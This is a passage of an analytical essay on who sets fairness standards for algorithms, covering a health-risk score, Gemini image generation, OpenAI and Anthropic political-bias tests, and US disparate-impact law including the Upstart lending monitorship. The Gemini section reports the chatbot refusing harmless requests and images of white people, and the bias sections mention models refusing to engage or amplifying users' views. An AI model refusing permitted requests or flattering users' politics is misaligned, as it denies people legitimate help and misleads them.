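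Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. American health care spends about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, to distrust of the health system, and to the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

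To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new models the same way, each on a different label. The table shows which patients each model placed in its highest-risk 3%.

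| Label | Share of all costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When the model predicts chronic conditions instead of total cost, the patients it selects account for 4.4 percentage points less of the costs and 4.3 points more of the illness, and the Black share of those selected nearly doubles. Accuracy can't be used to choose between the two labels, because someone first has to decide what the model should predict. None of the new models came close to a Black share of 46.5%, the simulation's estimate of what equal illness at the threshold would require.

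The manufacturer chose to predict costs because the programmes are partly meant to save money and cost data is easy to get from insurance claims. The rest of the industry had made the same choice, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

Outsiders were able to find the fault because they had the tool's inputs, outputs and objective as well as patients' health records, a combination that researchers studying commercial software rarely get. Doctors had the final say on most enrolments but had not made up for the fault. Enrolled patients were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from each band of scores.

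The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

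This is a large improvement, and it required no special debiasing algorithm. But the index still weighs illness against money, which requires a judgment about what a care programme is for. The manufacturer and a few academics made that judgment, and their account describes no role for patients in it.

### Gemini and the missing exceptions

Google's image generator failed because of a correction, whereas nobody had set out to correct anything in the health case. In February 2024 the company gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to create pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users got Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the chatbot apparently refused to show white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Google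 paused the feature about three weeks after launch.

Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google's users come from all over the world, he wrote, and if they ask for football players or someone walking a dog, they probably don't want to see people of only one ethnicity. The developers had therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people, but failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than they intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse images of any group.

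The explanation is plausible and fits the pictures, but it comes from the company itself and includes no details of what the tuning consisted of or who approved it.

The post sets out what Google thinks the standard should have been. A request for an unspecified person should produce a range of people, a request for a white veterinarian should produce a white veterinarian, and a request with a historical setting should produce an accurate picture. The last two rules would have prevented the images of Black Nazi soldiers, and proper testing would probably have revealed that the developers had left those rules out.

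The first rule is harder. The post treats it as obvious but doesn't say what range of people to show. Pictures of football players could reflect the players in the user's country or the world's population, or they could show every ethnic group equally often.

One web search team that Holstein and colleagues interviewed had faced a similar problem years earlier, when a search for "CEO" returned mostly images of white men. The team experimented with changing the results, but user studies showed that many people considered this unethical manipulation because they expected image search to show society as it is. A product manager on the team thought there was a strong case for showing as many types of people as possible, and more testing can't settle that disagreement, as with COMPAS.

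### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

Chatbots also answer political questions, where developers can't even rely on records of the world as it is. In late 2025, two leading laboratories published attempts to define an unbiased answer.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from American party platforms and cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

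Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means very biased. It looks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and declining to engage for no valid reason. The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models were least neutral when answering charged liberal questions.

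OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and code, so the figure can understate how common bias is in political responses. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

The norm comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, under which they should be objective by default, with the user in control. The company wrote answers to illustrate this norm and used them to check the grader. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that the paper shows something different from what the talk of objectivity suggests. He has a point, since none of the five faults is about whether an answer is true, and most concern how the chatbot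 talks to the user.

The test also relies on prior political judgments. One-sided coverage counts as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so someone has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. OpenAI also had to sort the questions, and it classed "Why are conservatives opposed to immigrants coming from the southern border?" as a neutrally worded liberal question, though many conservatives would reply that they oppose illegal entry, not immigrants.

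A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) described a different test, in which a model does the same task for two opposing sides, such as writing a persuasive essay for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the two responses in each of 1,350 pairs, which cover 150 topics. A model gets a low score for even-handedness if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other. The grader also records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views.

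Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 95% and 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Opposing views appeared in only 35% of Sonnet 4.5's answers, so a model can treat both sides alike while usually omitting objections to either. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

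Anthropic anticipated the objection that Claude was grading its own answers. On a sample of answers, GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgments of even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This agreement and the higher scores for two competitors make crude favouritism unlikely. The judgments could still be wrong, because models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes.

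The comparison between companies is weaker. Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, and had recently added instructions to that prompt to be politically even-handed. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so the gap between 94% and 89% is weak evidence of a difference between the underlying models.

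OpenAI and Anthropic also define neutrality differently. OpenAI checks each answer for slant, while Anthropic compares the model's answers to requests from opposing sides. A strongly partisan essay passes Anthropic's test if the model would write an equally good one for the other side.

Matching can lower the score of a model that honestly reports that the evidence favours one side, because the grader looks for evidence of similar strength on both. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, and to present several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus, which means someone has to decide where a consensus exists. Both tests concentrate on American politics, and pairs of opposing prompts have no obvious place for a third position. Anthropic says that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

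Researchers can let users, rather than the developer and its grader, judge whether a model is slanted. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models (reported in Harrison, 2025). But people can perceive slant in a true statement, so this method measures acceptance better than it measures bias.

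### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers know their systems best, including which combinations of metrics are possible and how a correction will affect the rest of the product. In these cases, however, the decisive knowledge came from outside engineering. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, but using cost as the label did not account for this. Engineering expertise is even less help in deciding which political viewpoints are legitimate.

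Developers can also act quickly. Google switched off a faulty feature within weeks, and Anthropic can rewrite a system prompt at any time, whereas a new law may take years. This is a good reason to let developers act first, but not to give them final authority, because they could make quick repairs within publicly set limits, as insurers do when they adjust premiums.

Developers have a reasonable claim to set the standard because the public blames them for what their products do, and it seems unfair to take away their control and leave them with the blame. But people can blame a company only for harms they notice, and a company that answers only for those has little reason to look for others. Google apologised after its image generator produced a picture of a Black Nazi soldier, which anyone could see was wrong and post online. A patient who missed out on a care programme because of a score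 had no way of knowing, and the manufacturer began work on a new label only after outsiders brought it their results.

Finally, dissatisfied customers can switch to another product. This works best for chatbots, because someone who finds ChatGPT slanted can try Claude or Grok, and published comparisons make the choice easier. Businesses that build on Claude can also configure it to reflect their own values. If many chatbots with different outlooks compete, perhaps no single definition of neutrality has to prevail.

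But customers leave over what bothers them, which may not be bias. Some people enjoy a chatbot that amplifies their opinions, so competition might reward this behavior even though OpenAI's test counts it as a fault.

The argument fails for most people whom a system scores. The hospital, not the patients, bought the health-risk tool, so the patients could not cancel it. Even the hospital would have gained little by changing suppliers, because predicting cost was the industry's usual approach. People also cannot leave a system that depicts them in pictures made for somebody else.

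### Developers and the five tests

Developers have only a weak mandate to set corrective standards. Their general freedom to sell a product may be enough to justify choosing a chatbot's tone, where the stakes are usually low and users have alternatives, but not deciding who gets scarce medical help. A health system may have a mandate to allocate care, but this does not obviously allow a vendor to redefine need as expense. Voters did not ask OpenAI or Anthropic to define political neutrality, although the US government has since made its own demands for neutral chatbots.

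The two laboratories do much better at giving public reasons for their standards. Both explain what they count as political bias and why, in terms that people of any party can assess. Google explained its standard only after the product had failed, and a team that keeps no record of its fairness requirements has no documented reasons to make public.

People outside the company have little influence. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. These sessions may well improve the product, but OpenAI is free to ignore the feedback. Anthropic went further in a separate experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, which used the public's views to write principles for a model.

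Developers are good at choosing metrics but weaker at choosing labels and defining groups, which require knowledge of hospitals, cultures or politics that a product team may lack. They can get this knowledge from outside experts, as the manufacturer of the health-risk algorithm did when it worked with the researchers who had criticised it.

Anthropic's bias test is easier to challenge than OpenAI's. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so a critic can rerun the test with a different grader or different topics. OpenAI's post gives sample questions and a simplified version of its grading instructions. A critic can use these to dispute the definition of bias but not to repeat the measurement. Many companies offer less than either. Contacts often declined to be interviewed by Holstein and colleagues because they feared bad publicity or revealing trade secrets.

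*Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative AI, argues that without shared and auditable evaluation methods, nobody can reliably tell whether a claimed improvement is robust. It proposes that developers publish a "Fairness Card" listing the prompts, settings, treatment of refusals, groups and scoring used for every result. This would make it much harder for a developer to pass its own test by choosing convenient conditions. But the developer would still choose the test, and a critic who showed that the test was wrong could not make the developer adopt another.

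## The standard set by disparate-impact law

Outsiders who think a developer has chosen the wrong fairness test can usually only complain. American anti-discrimination law gives some of them a stronger remedy: a court can order an employer or lender to stop using a practice that harms a protected group without good reason. The law forbids disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. It also forbids unjustified disparate impact, or disproportionate harm from a rule that is neutral on its face, even if nobody intended the harm. Complaints about biased models mostly concern disparate impact, since developers rarely set out to disadvantage a group.

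### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

The doctrine comes from a dispute at a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers there only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the departments reserved for white workers. When the company dropped that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma for transfers out of the Labor Department. On the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law against job discrimination, took effect, the company also introduced two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work outside the Labor Department.

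In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for thirteen Black employees who had challenged the company's job requirements, including a high school diploma. An appeals court had found no intention to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Supreme Court held that Title VII nevertheless forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show that they are related to job performance. Duke Power had never properly studied whether its requirements predicted good work, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do their jobs well and win promotions.

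The Court also said that Title VII does not require employers to prefer less qualified applicants because they belong to a minority. A large disparity can therefore be lawful if the practice behind it is justified.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court made these cases harder to win, partly by relieving employers of the burden of proving that a practice was necessary. Congress responded in 1991 by writing the doctrine into Title VII. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) sets out the three steps:

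1. The claimant shows that a practice has a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves the employer's legitimate needs.

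Lawyers call the practice in the last step a less discriminatory alternative. Such alternatives matter a great deal for algorithms because a developer can produce thousands of versions of a model far more easily than Duke Power could have designed a new aptitude test.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Lawyers often begin measuring a disparity with the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court cited census figures showing that 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. If Duke Power's applicants had resembled the state's population, the diploma rule alone would have produced an impact ratio of 12 / 34, or 0.35. In another employer's case, 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used, for a ratio of 0.10.

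Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Since 34% of white applicants met the diploma requirement, at least 27.2% of Black applicants would have to meet it for the requirement to pass. Amsterdam's first model would also have failed if the American rule applied there, because it left 65% of Dutch applicants and 47% of non-Dutch applicants unflagged in the city's test data, a ratio of 0.72.

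The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for enforcement from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. It never had the force of a statute, because, as the EEOC (2026) acknowledges, Title VII lets the agency issue binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. In October 2026 the EEOC moved to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, but liability for disparate impact comes from Title VII itself (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026).

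An employer can still face a disparate-impact claim when the ratio is above 0.80. If it hires 50% of 10,000 white applicants and 42% of 10,000 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.84, but chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap among so many people. A ratio below 0.80 proves little by itself. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, but picking eight of the twenty at random would select three or fewer women about a third of the time.

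Courts disagree about whether a statistically significant gap must also be large enough to matter in practice. One federal appeals court held in 2014 that claimants do not have to show this. Another rejected a claim in 1991 because the gap, though statistically significant, was small.

Treating four-fifths as a target would also be a mistake, because the ratio depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98% of white applicants and 95% of Black applicants, the ratio of approvals is 0.97, well above four-fifths, but Black applicants are two and a half times as likely to be refused. The ratio also depends on who applies. A lender could raise it by advertising to Black borrowers only if they have excellent credit, and still lend to fewer Black people than a competitor with a lower ratio.

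The impact ratio does not account for qualifications, so it is a form of statistical parity, one of the four metrics applied to Amsterdam's model. The law does not require statistical parity, but an employer or lender with a poor ratio has to justify its practice, and qualifications are considered at that stage.

### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

Legislatures have settled more of the corrective standard than any product team could on its own authority. Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act add other characteristics between them, including age, disability and marital status. The law also assigns the burden of proof at each step of a disparate-impact case.

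*Griggs* also partly settled which outcome a model should predict. A test must measure whether someone can do the job, so an employer can't defend a model merely by showing that it accurately predicts who has a diploma. But the employer still decides how to measure good work, and if it uses supervisors' ratings, the model can repeat the supervisors' prejudices, much as Amsterdam's model could repeat those of its investigators.

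The words "business necessity" in the 1991 Act do not settle how high an employer may set the pass mark on a test. In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Waxman, Lee and colleagues addressed what an employer must prove to justify a cutoff score on an entry-level test with a disparate impact on women.

The hardest gap to fill concerns less discriminatory alternatives. To show that one exists, somebody has to choose a measure of discrimination, a baseline model to compare the alternative with, and a limit on how much accuracy the alternative may lose. The baseline is normally the model the company already uses. Its developers have tuned it to score well on their own measure of accuracy, so almost any alternative will look worse by that measure.

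The wording of the standard also varies. The 1991 Act requires an alternative that serves the employer's legitimate needs, but the National Law Review's *Is Disparate Impact Dead?* (2026) summarises this as an "equally effective" alternative, a phrase that goes back to *Wards Cove*. The federal housing department deliberately left that phrase out of its 2013 rule on disparate impact. A model that loses a little accuracy might serve a lender's needs without being equally effective, so the wording could decide a case.

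In 2022, the American civil rights law firm Relman Colfax knew of no agency or court that had set a numerical threshold for an acceptable loss of accuracy. In practice, compliance teams and consultants decide. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes lenders that set their own limits, such as rejecting an alternative model if a standard measure of accuracy falls by 5%.

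### The Upstart agreement

Relman Colfax had been hired to test a real lending model against these requirements. Upstart's platform uses machine learning to decide who gets consumer loans and at what price. The model's inputs include where applicants studied as well as the usual credit data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued in a report that this made loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings.

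Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, signed a contract that December. Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart would give Relman Colfax access to its data, pay up to $1.75 million for the work and adopt the firm's recommendations. In return, the two groups promised not to sue Upstart over its platform's compliance with the lending laws while the agreement lasted.

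The monitor had the final say on its reports, and its pay did not depend on its conclusions. But if Upstart refused a recommendation, the advocates could only end the agreement and regain their freedom to sue under the lending laws. They could not ask a court to enforce Upstart's promise.

Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-exam scores and used graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the income figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group, so that as a group they had the same average as other colleges. Upstart made these substantial changes to the standard after advocates and senators had complained but before any court was involved.

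### What the monitor found

The monitor first checked for disparate treatment. A lender generally may not use race, or a close proxy for it, as an input. A close proxy is a variable that is useful to the model only or mainly because it correlates with race. The monitor found no evidence of such proxies, but it warned that it had examined variables one at a time, and a machine-learning model can combine several harmless variables into a proxy.

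To test for disparate impact, the monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, such as white applicants for the racial comparisons. It treated any ratio below 0.90 as a reason to look for alternatives, a stricter threshold than four-fifths. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in data from 2021 and again in early 2022. Women and, in 2022, Hispanic applicants also had lower approval rates, but their ratios stayed above 0.90. Differences in interest rates were too small to meet the monitor's threshold for concern.

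Even when the law defined the groups, the monitor had to decide which ones it could test. It had to estimate applicants' race, and it left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable. As a result, nobody in the monitorship could say how the model treated these two legally protected groups.

The records also covered only people whom Upstart had approved and who had taken the loan. If an earlier version of the model had wrongly rejected a good borrower, no repayment record existed to correct the mistake.

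### Two alternative models

The monitor searched for alternatives by removing different combinations of variables from the model and changing its training settings. Race was not an input to any version. The monitor measured each version's disparities and prediction error, and discarded most versions because they were too inaccurate or did little to reduce the disparities. It concentrated on two, which the public report calls Model 2 and Model 4.

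| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Effect on Black applicants' approval ratio | Improves | Improves more, to at least 0.90 |
| Change in the number of accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart's partners are the banks and investors who fund the loans. Upstart earns a fee for each loan an applicant accepts, so its direct income would have risen under either model, while its partners would have borne the expected loss. Upstart argued that it would suffer later if disappointed partners took their money elsewhere. Whether a less discriminatory model serves the lender's "legitimate needs" therefore depends partly on whether those include its partners' needs.

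The monitor preferred Model 2. Only Model 4 is described as bringing every group to 0.90, so Model 2 probably left Black applicants below the monitor's own threshold for a serious disparity. The monitor put its limit on lost accuracy ahead of its limit on inequality. With the opposite priority, it would have chosen Model 4.

Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later versions rather than formally recommending Model 2.

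### The impasse over comparable performance

The method depended on how much worse an alternative could perform and still count as comparable. Upstart tested its model by training it on part of its data, measuring the error on the rest, and repeating this with different parts held back. The monitor used the variation between five such tests to estimate the uncertainty in the model's average error. It calculated a standard error of 10 points, meaning that the average from a fresh set of tests would fall within 10 points of the reported one about 68% of the time. An alternative counted as comparable if its average error fell within that range, which Model 2's did and Model 4's did not.

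Upstart preferred to compare the two models directly, on the same batches of loans. This method can give a different result from the monitor's. Suppose the existing model's errors on five batches are 70, 80, 100, 120 and 130, and an alternative's errors are 75, 85, 105, 125 and 135. The existing model averages 100 with a standard error of about 11, so the alternative's average of 105 is well within the monitor's range. But the alternative did worse on every batch. Some batches are harder to predict than others, and a direct comparison removes that variation because it tests both models on the same batches.

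Upstart was therefore right that its method is better at detecting a real difference in accuracy. The monitor replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter to a lender. It trained two models on older loans, one less discriminatory than the other. On loans from the same period, the less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points higher. On later loans, from early 2019, its error was only 0.4 points higher, and it did better than the other model on two of five batches. This is useful evidence that small differences may not last, although the monitor had to use a simplified model and some information from the later loans had leaked into the choice of variables.

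The monitor's range is still a poor measure of how much accuracy a lender can give up. It narrows with more testing, even though the value of an accurate prediction stays the same. With the 15 tests that Upstart normally ran, the range would have been closer to 5 points than 10, leaving Model 2 just inside it. With enough data, hardly any alternative could pass. Upstart's approach has a similar problem, because enough data would let it detect a trivial loss of accuracy and reject an alternative for it.

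A better guide may be how much accuracy the company gives up when fairness is not at stake. The monitor mentions lenders that keep using a model until its performance drops by 5%, and it would be hard for them to call the same drop unacceptable in a fairer model. Upstart usually didn't update its model for an improvement of less than one point. This suggests that it could accept a loss of up to one point with little objection, but switching to Model 2 would have meant a loss of almost five points.

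The estimated 3.6% fall in partners' profit rests on the assumption that the existing model predicted borrowers' behaviour perfectly, so any model that disagreed with it had to look worse. The monitor knew this was false and found that the existing model overpredicted defaults. Model 2 was about as good as the existing model at predicting default alone. The remaining loss of profit seems to have come largely from predicting which borrowers would repay early. Early repayment deprives investors of interest, but it is not a sign that borrowers can't afford their loans.

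The monitor and Upstart never agreed. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), warned that a company that insists on equal performance will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, so that even elaborate testing "risks simply becoming window-dressing". No court had ruled on comparable facts, and the monitor conceded that one might side with Upstart.

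Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It also developed a new search method based on adversarial debiasing, in which a second model looks for disparities in the first and provides feedback to reduce them. Citing operational costs, Upstart planned to use this method for ordinary disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80, and an older method between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor objected to this plan, under which four-fifths determined when Upstart would use its best tools, although the law gives the number no such role.

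In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), Upstart's Nat Hoopes said the company's own measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's. The monitor had not verified this. Ashok Chandran of the Legal Defense Fund said the outcome showed the need for more guidance from regulators.

Guidance would help, but several experts quoted in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024) said lenders would try to game any precise metric. Kareem Saleh, whose company tests lending models for fairness, thought reasonable people could disagree about the right answer and doubted that regulators would settle it. Such disagreement seems a good reason for a public body to hear the arguments and set the limit. Because no public body had done so, Upstart set the limit itself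 when it declined to accept the monitor's.

### Searching for a fairer model

The monitor could look for alternatives because Upstart had given it access to its data. Ordinary claimants don't have that access, even though the law requires them to prove that an alternative exists. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies in areas covered by civil rights law should have a duty to make a reasonable search for alternatives themselves. They point out that many models can be about equally accurate on the same task but affect protected groups very differently. A developer who stops at the first good model may therefore cause a disparity that a modest search would have avoided.

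This is a strong argument for searching for alternatives, but a duty to search does not determine which ones a company must accept. The Upstart dispute was over that question, and it arose after a search had succeeded.

A search may also fail to find a less discriminatory model because the search was poor. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) partly solves this problem for linear models, which add up weighted inputs to reach a decision. Its method either finds a less discriminatory model or proves that none exists within chosen limits, including the measure of disparity and the minimum acceptable performance. Because someone has to set those limits, the proof can't settle the choices on which Upstart and its monitor disagreed. It also covers only the type of model searched.

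Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, doubt that any purely numerical definition will work. Someone who tries thousands of models on the same records will find a few that look both fair and accurate by luck, and the advantage may not hold for new applicants. They conclude that the law must rely partly on judgments of what is reasonable. Testing models on data held back from the search reduces the problem, but a court would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

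### New York's audits without correction

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires covered employers to have an independent auditor examine their automated hiring tools each year, to publish a summary of the results, and to notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

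Local Law 144 specifies a metric, which Title VII does not, but it sets no minimum. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.30, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144, although it may face a claim under Title VII. The required ratios also do not cover age or disability.

Publication might still shame employers into improving their tools, or give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Those risks also give employers a reason not to publish. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

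The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor, is the sole basis for a decision, or can override human judgment. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and outsiders cannot tell an employer with no covered tool from one that has ignored the law.

City officials also missed potential violations of the disclosure law. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) reviewed the same 32 companies as the city and found at least 17 potential cases of noncompliance, while the city had found one.

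### Mobley v. Workday

Most employers buy their screening software, so the vendor may make the important choices instead of the employer. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, concerns whether rejected applicants can hold the vendor liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that employers rejected him every time. He claims Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

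In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims against Workday go ahead on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Employers had allegedly let Workday decide which applicants to reject, which is traditionally part of the employer's role in hiring. If the theory holds, vendors will have a reason to test their models before selling them, and claimants will be able to sue the company that has the evidence.

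In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, and in July she extended it to applicants screened with HiredScore, software that Workday had acquired. A collective action lets people with similar claims join one case, which helps because a single rejected applicant can rarely show a pattern. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated.

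The standard for age is also weaker than the one for race. Under federal age-discrimination law, an employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Claimants cannot defeat that defence merely by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. If a vendor's model disadvantaged older and Black applicants equally, the vendor might have to change it for Black applicants but not for older ones.

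### Disparate-impact law and the five tests

Disparate-impact law has a much stronger claim to public authority than a developer's private policy. Elected legislators passed Title VII and amended it after disagreeing with the Supreme Court. Their mandate weakens as the choices become more technical. Neither Relman Colfax, which decided that a model could lose 10 points but not 15, nor Upstart, which rejected that limit, had a public mandate to do so.

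Judges publish their reasons, and the business necessity defense requires employers to give theirs. The Upstart reports also explain the monitor's method in unusual detail. But the agreement prohibited the monitor from publishing specific test results, so the public knows that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 but not how far below. Readers can assess the argument about lost accuracy but cannot see how much inequality accepting that loss would have removed.

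Affected people influence the standard mainly through elections and lawsuits. In the Upstart case, two advocacy groups could comment on the monitor's methods and draft reports, and their earlier complaints had helped cause the changes to the education data. Both groups had relevant expertise, but borrowers had not chosen them, and the agreement reserved no role for applicants whom Upstart had rejected. Those applicants might have disagreed with the groups about whether a modest gain in approvals was worth having immediately.

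Courts can judge whether a justification is honest and fits the evidence, but judges generally need experts to evaluate a model. Disparate-impact doctrine has the advantage of not requiring equality on every metric at once, which would be impossible. It can instead leave the choice of metric to whichever expert a party hires.

The law's greatest strength is openness to challenge. A claimant can obtain internal documents, question a company's experts and appeal, and a judge can order a change the company does not want. The federal government has retreated from enforcing disparate-impact law, which removes one source of challenges, but the National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026) notes that private claimants and many state agencies can still bring cases.

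These powers are hard to use. A rejected applicant sees one decision, not the pattern across thousands, and may not know that a model was involved. Litigation also takes longer than updating software. Even though Upstart cooperated, it had replaced its model by the time the monitor finished evaluating it.

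## The claim that correcting unequal outcomes is itself discrimination

Upstart and its monitor disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up to shrink a disparity, but both assumed that a lender may try to shrink one. The Trump administration disputes that assumption. It argues that disparate-impact law pushes firms to make decisions based on race, which makes the correction itself discrimination. If the argument is right, firms should not adjust for such gaps at all, whatever metric they use or however small a gap they tolerate.

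### The argument in four premises

The fullest official version is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A firm risks liability whenever a neutral practice harms one group more than another, and nearly every practice does.
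2. To avoid that risk, the firm watches its results by race and sex and changes its practices because of what it sees.
3. Changing a practice because of its racial results is disparate treatment, even if the new practice is neutral on its face.
4. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, so the government may not push private firms into doing it either.

On this argument, the government may not impose liability for unequal outcomes alone. The argument is strongest for race. The Supreme Court reviews government distinctions by sex less strictly, so liability for a tool that disadvantages women would conflict less with the Constitution.

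### Whether liability makes firms count by race

In Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), President Trump wrote that disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. This misdescribes the doctrine, which requires a claimant to show that a particular practice caused the disparity and then lets the employer justify that practice. As the Office of Legal Counsel itself notes, the Supreme Court refused in *Wards Cove* to infer a violation from workforce statistics alone.

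The Office's own version is more careful. It argues that justifying a practice is expensive and the result is uncertain, so a cautious employer may prefer to eliminate the disparity. The 1978 guidelines, for example, list as many as 34 "essential" items for documenting a study of whether a test predicts good work. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, goes further. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* claims that balancing outcomes across groups is the only reliable protection against a lawsuit.

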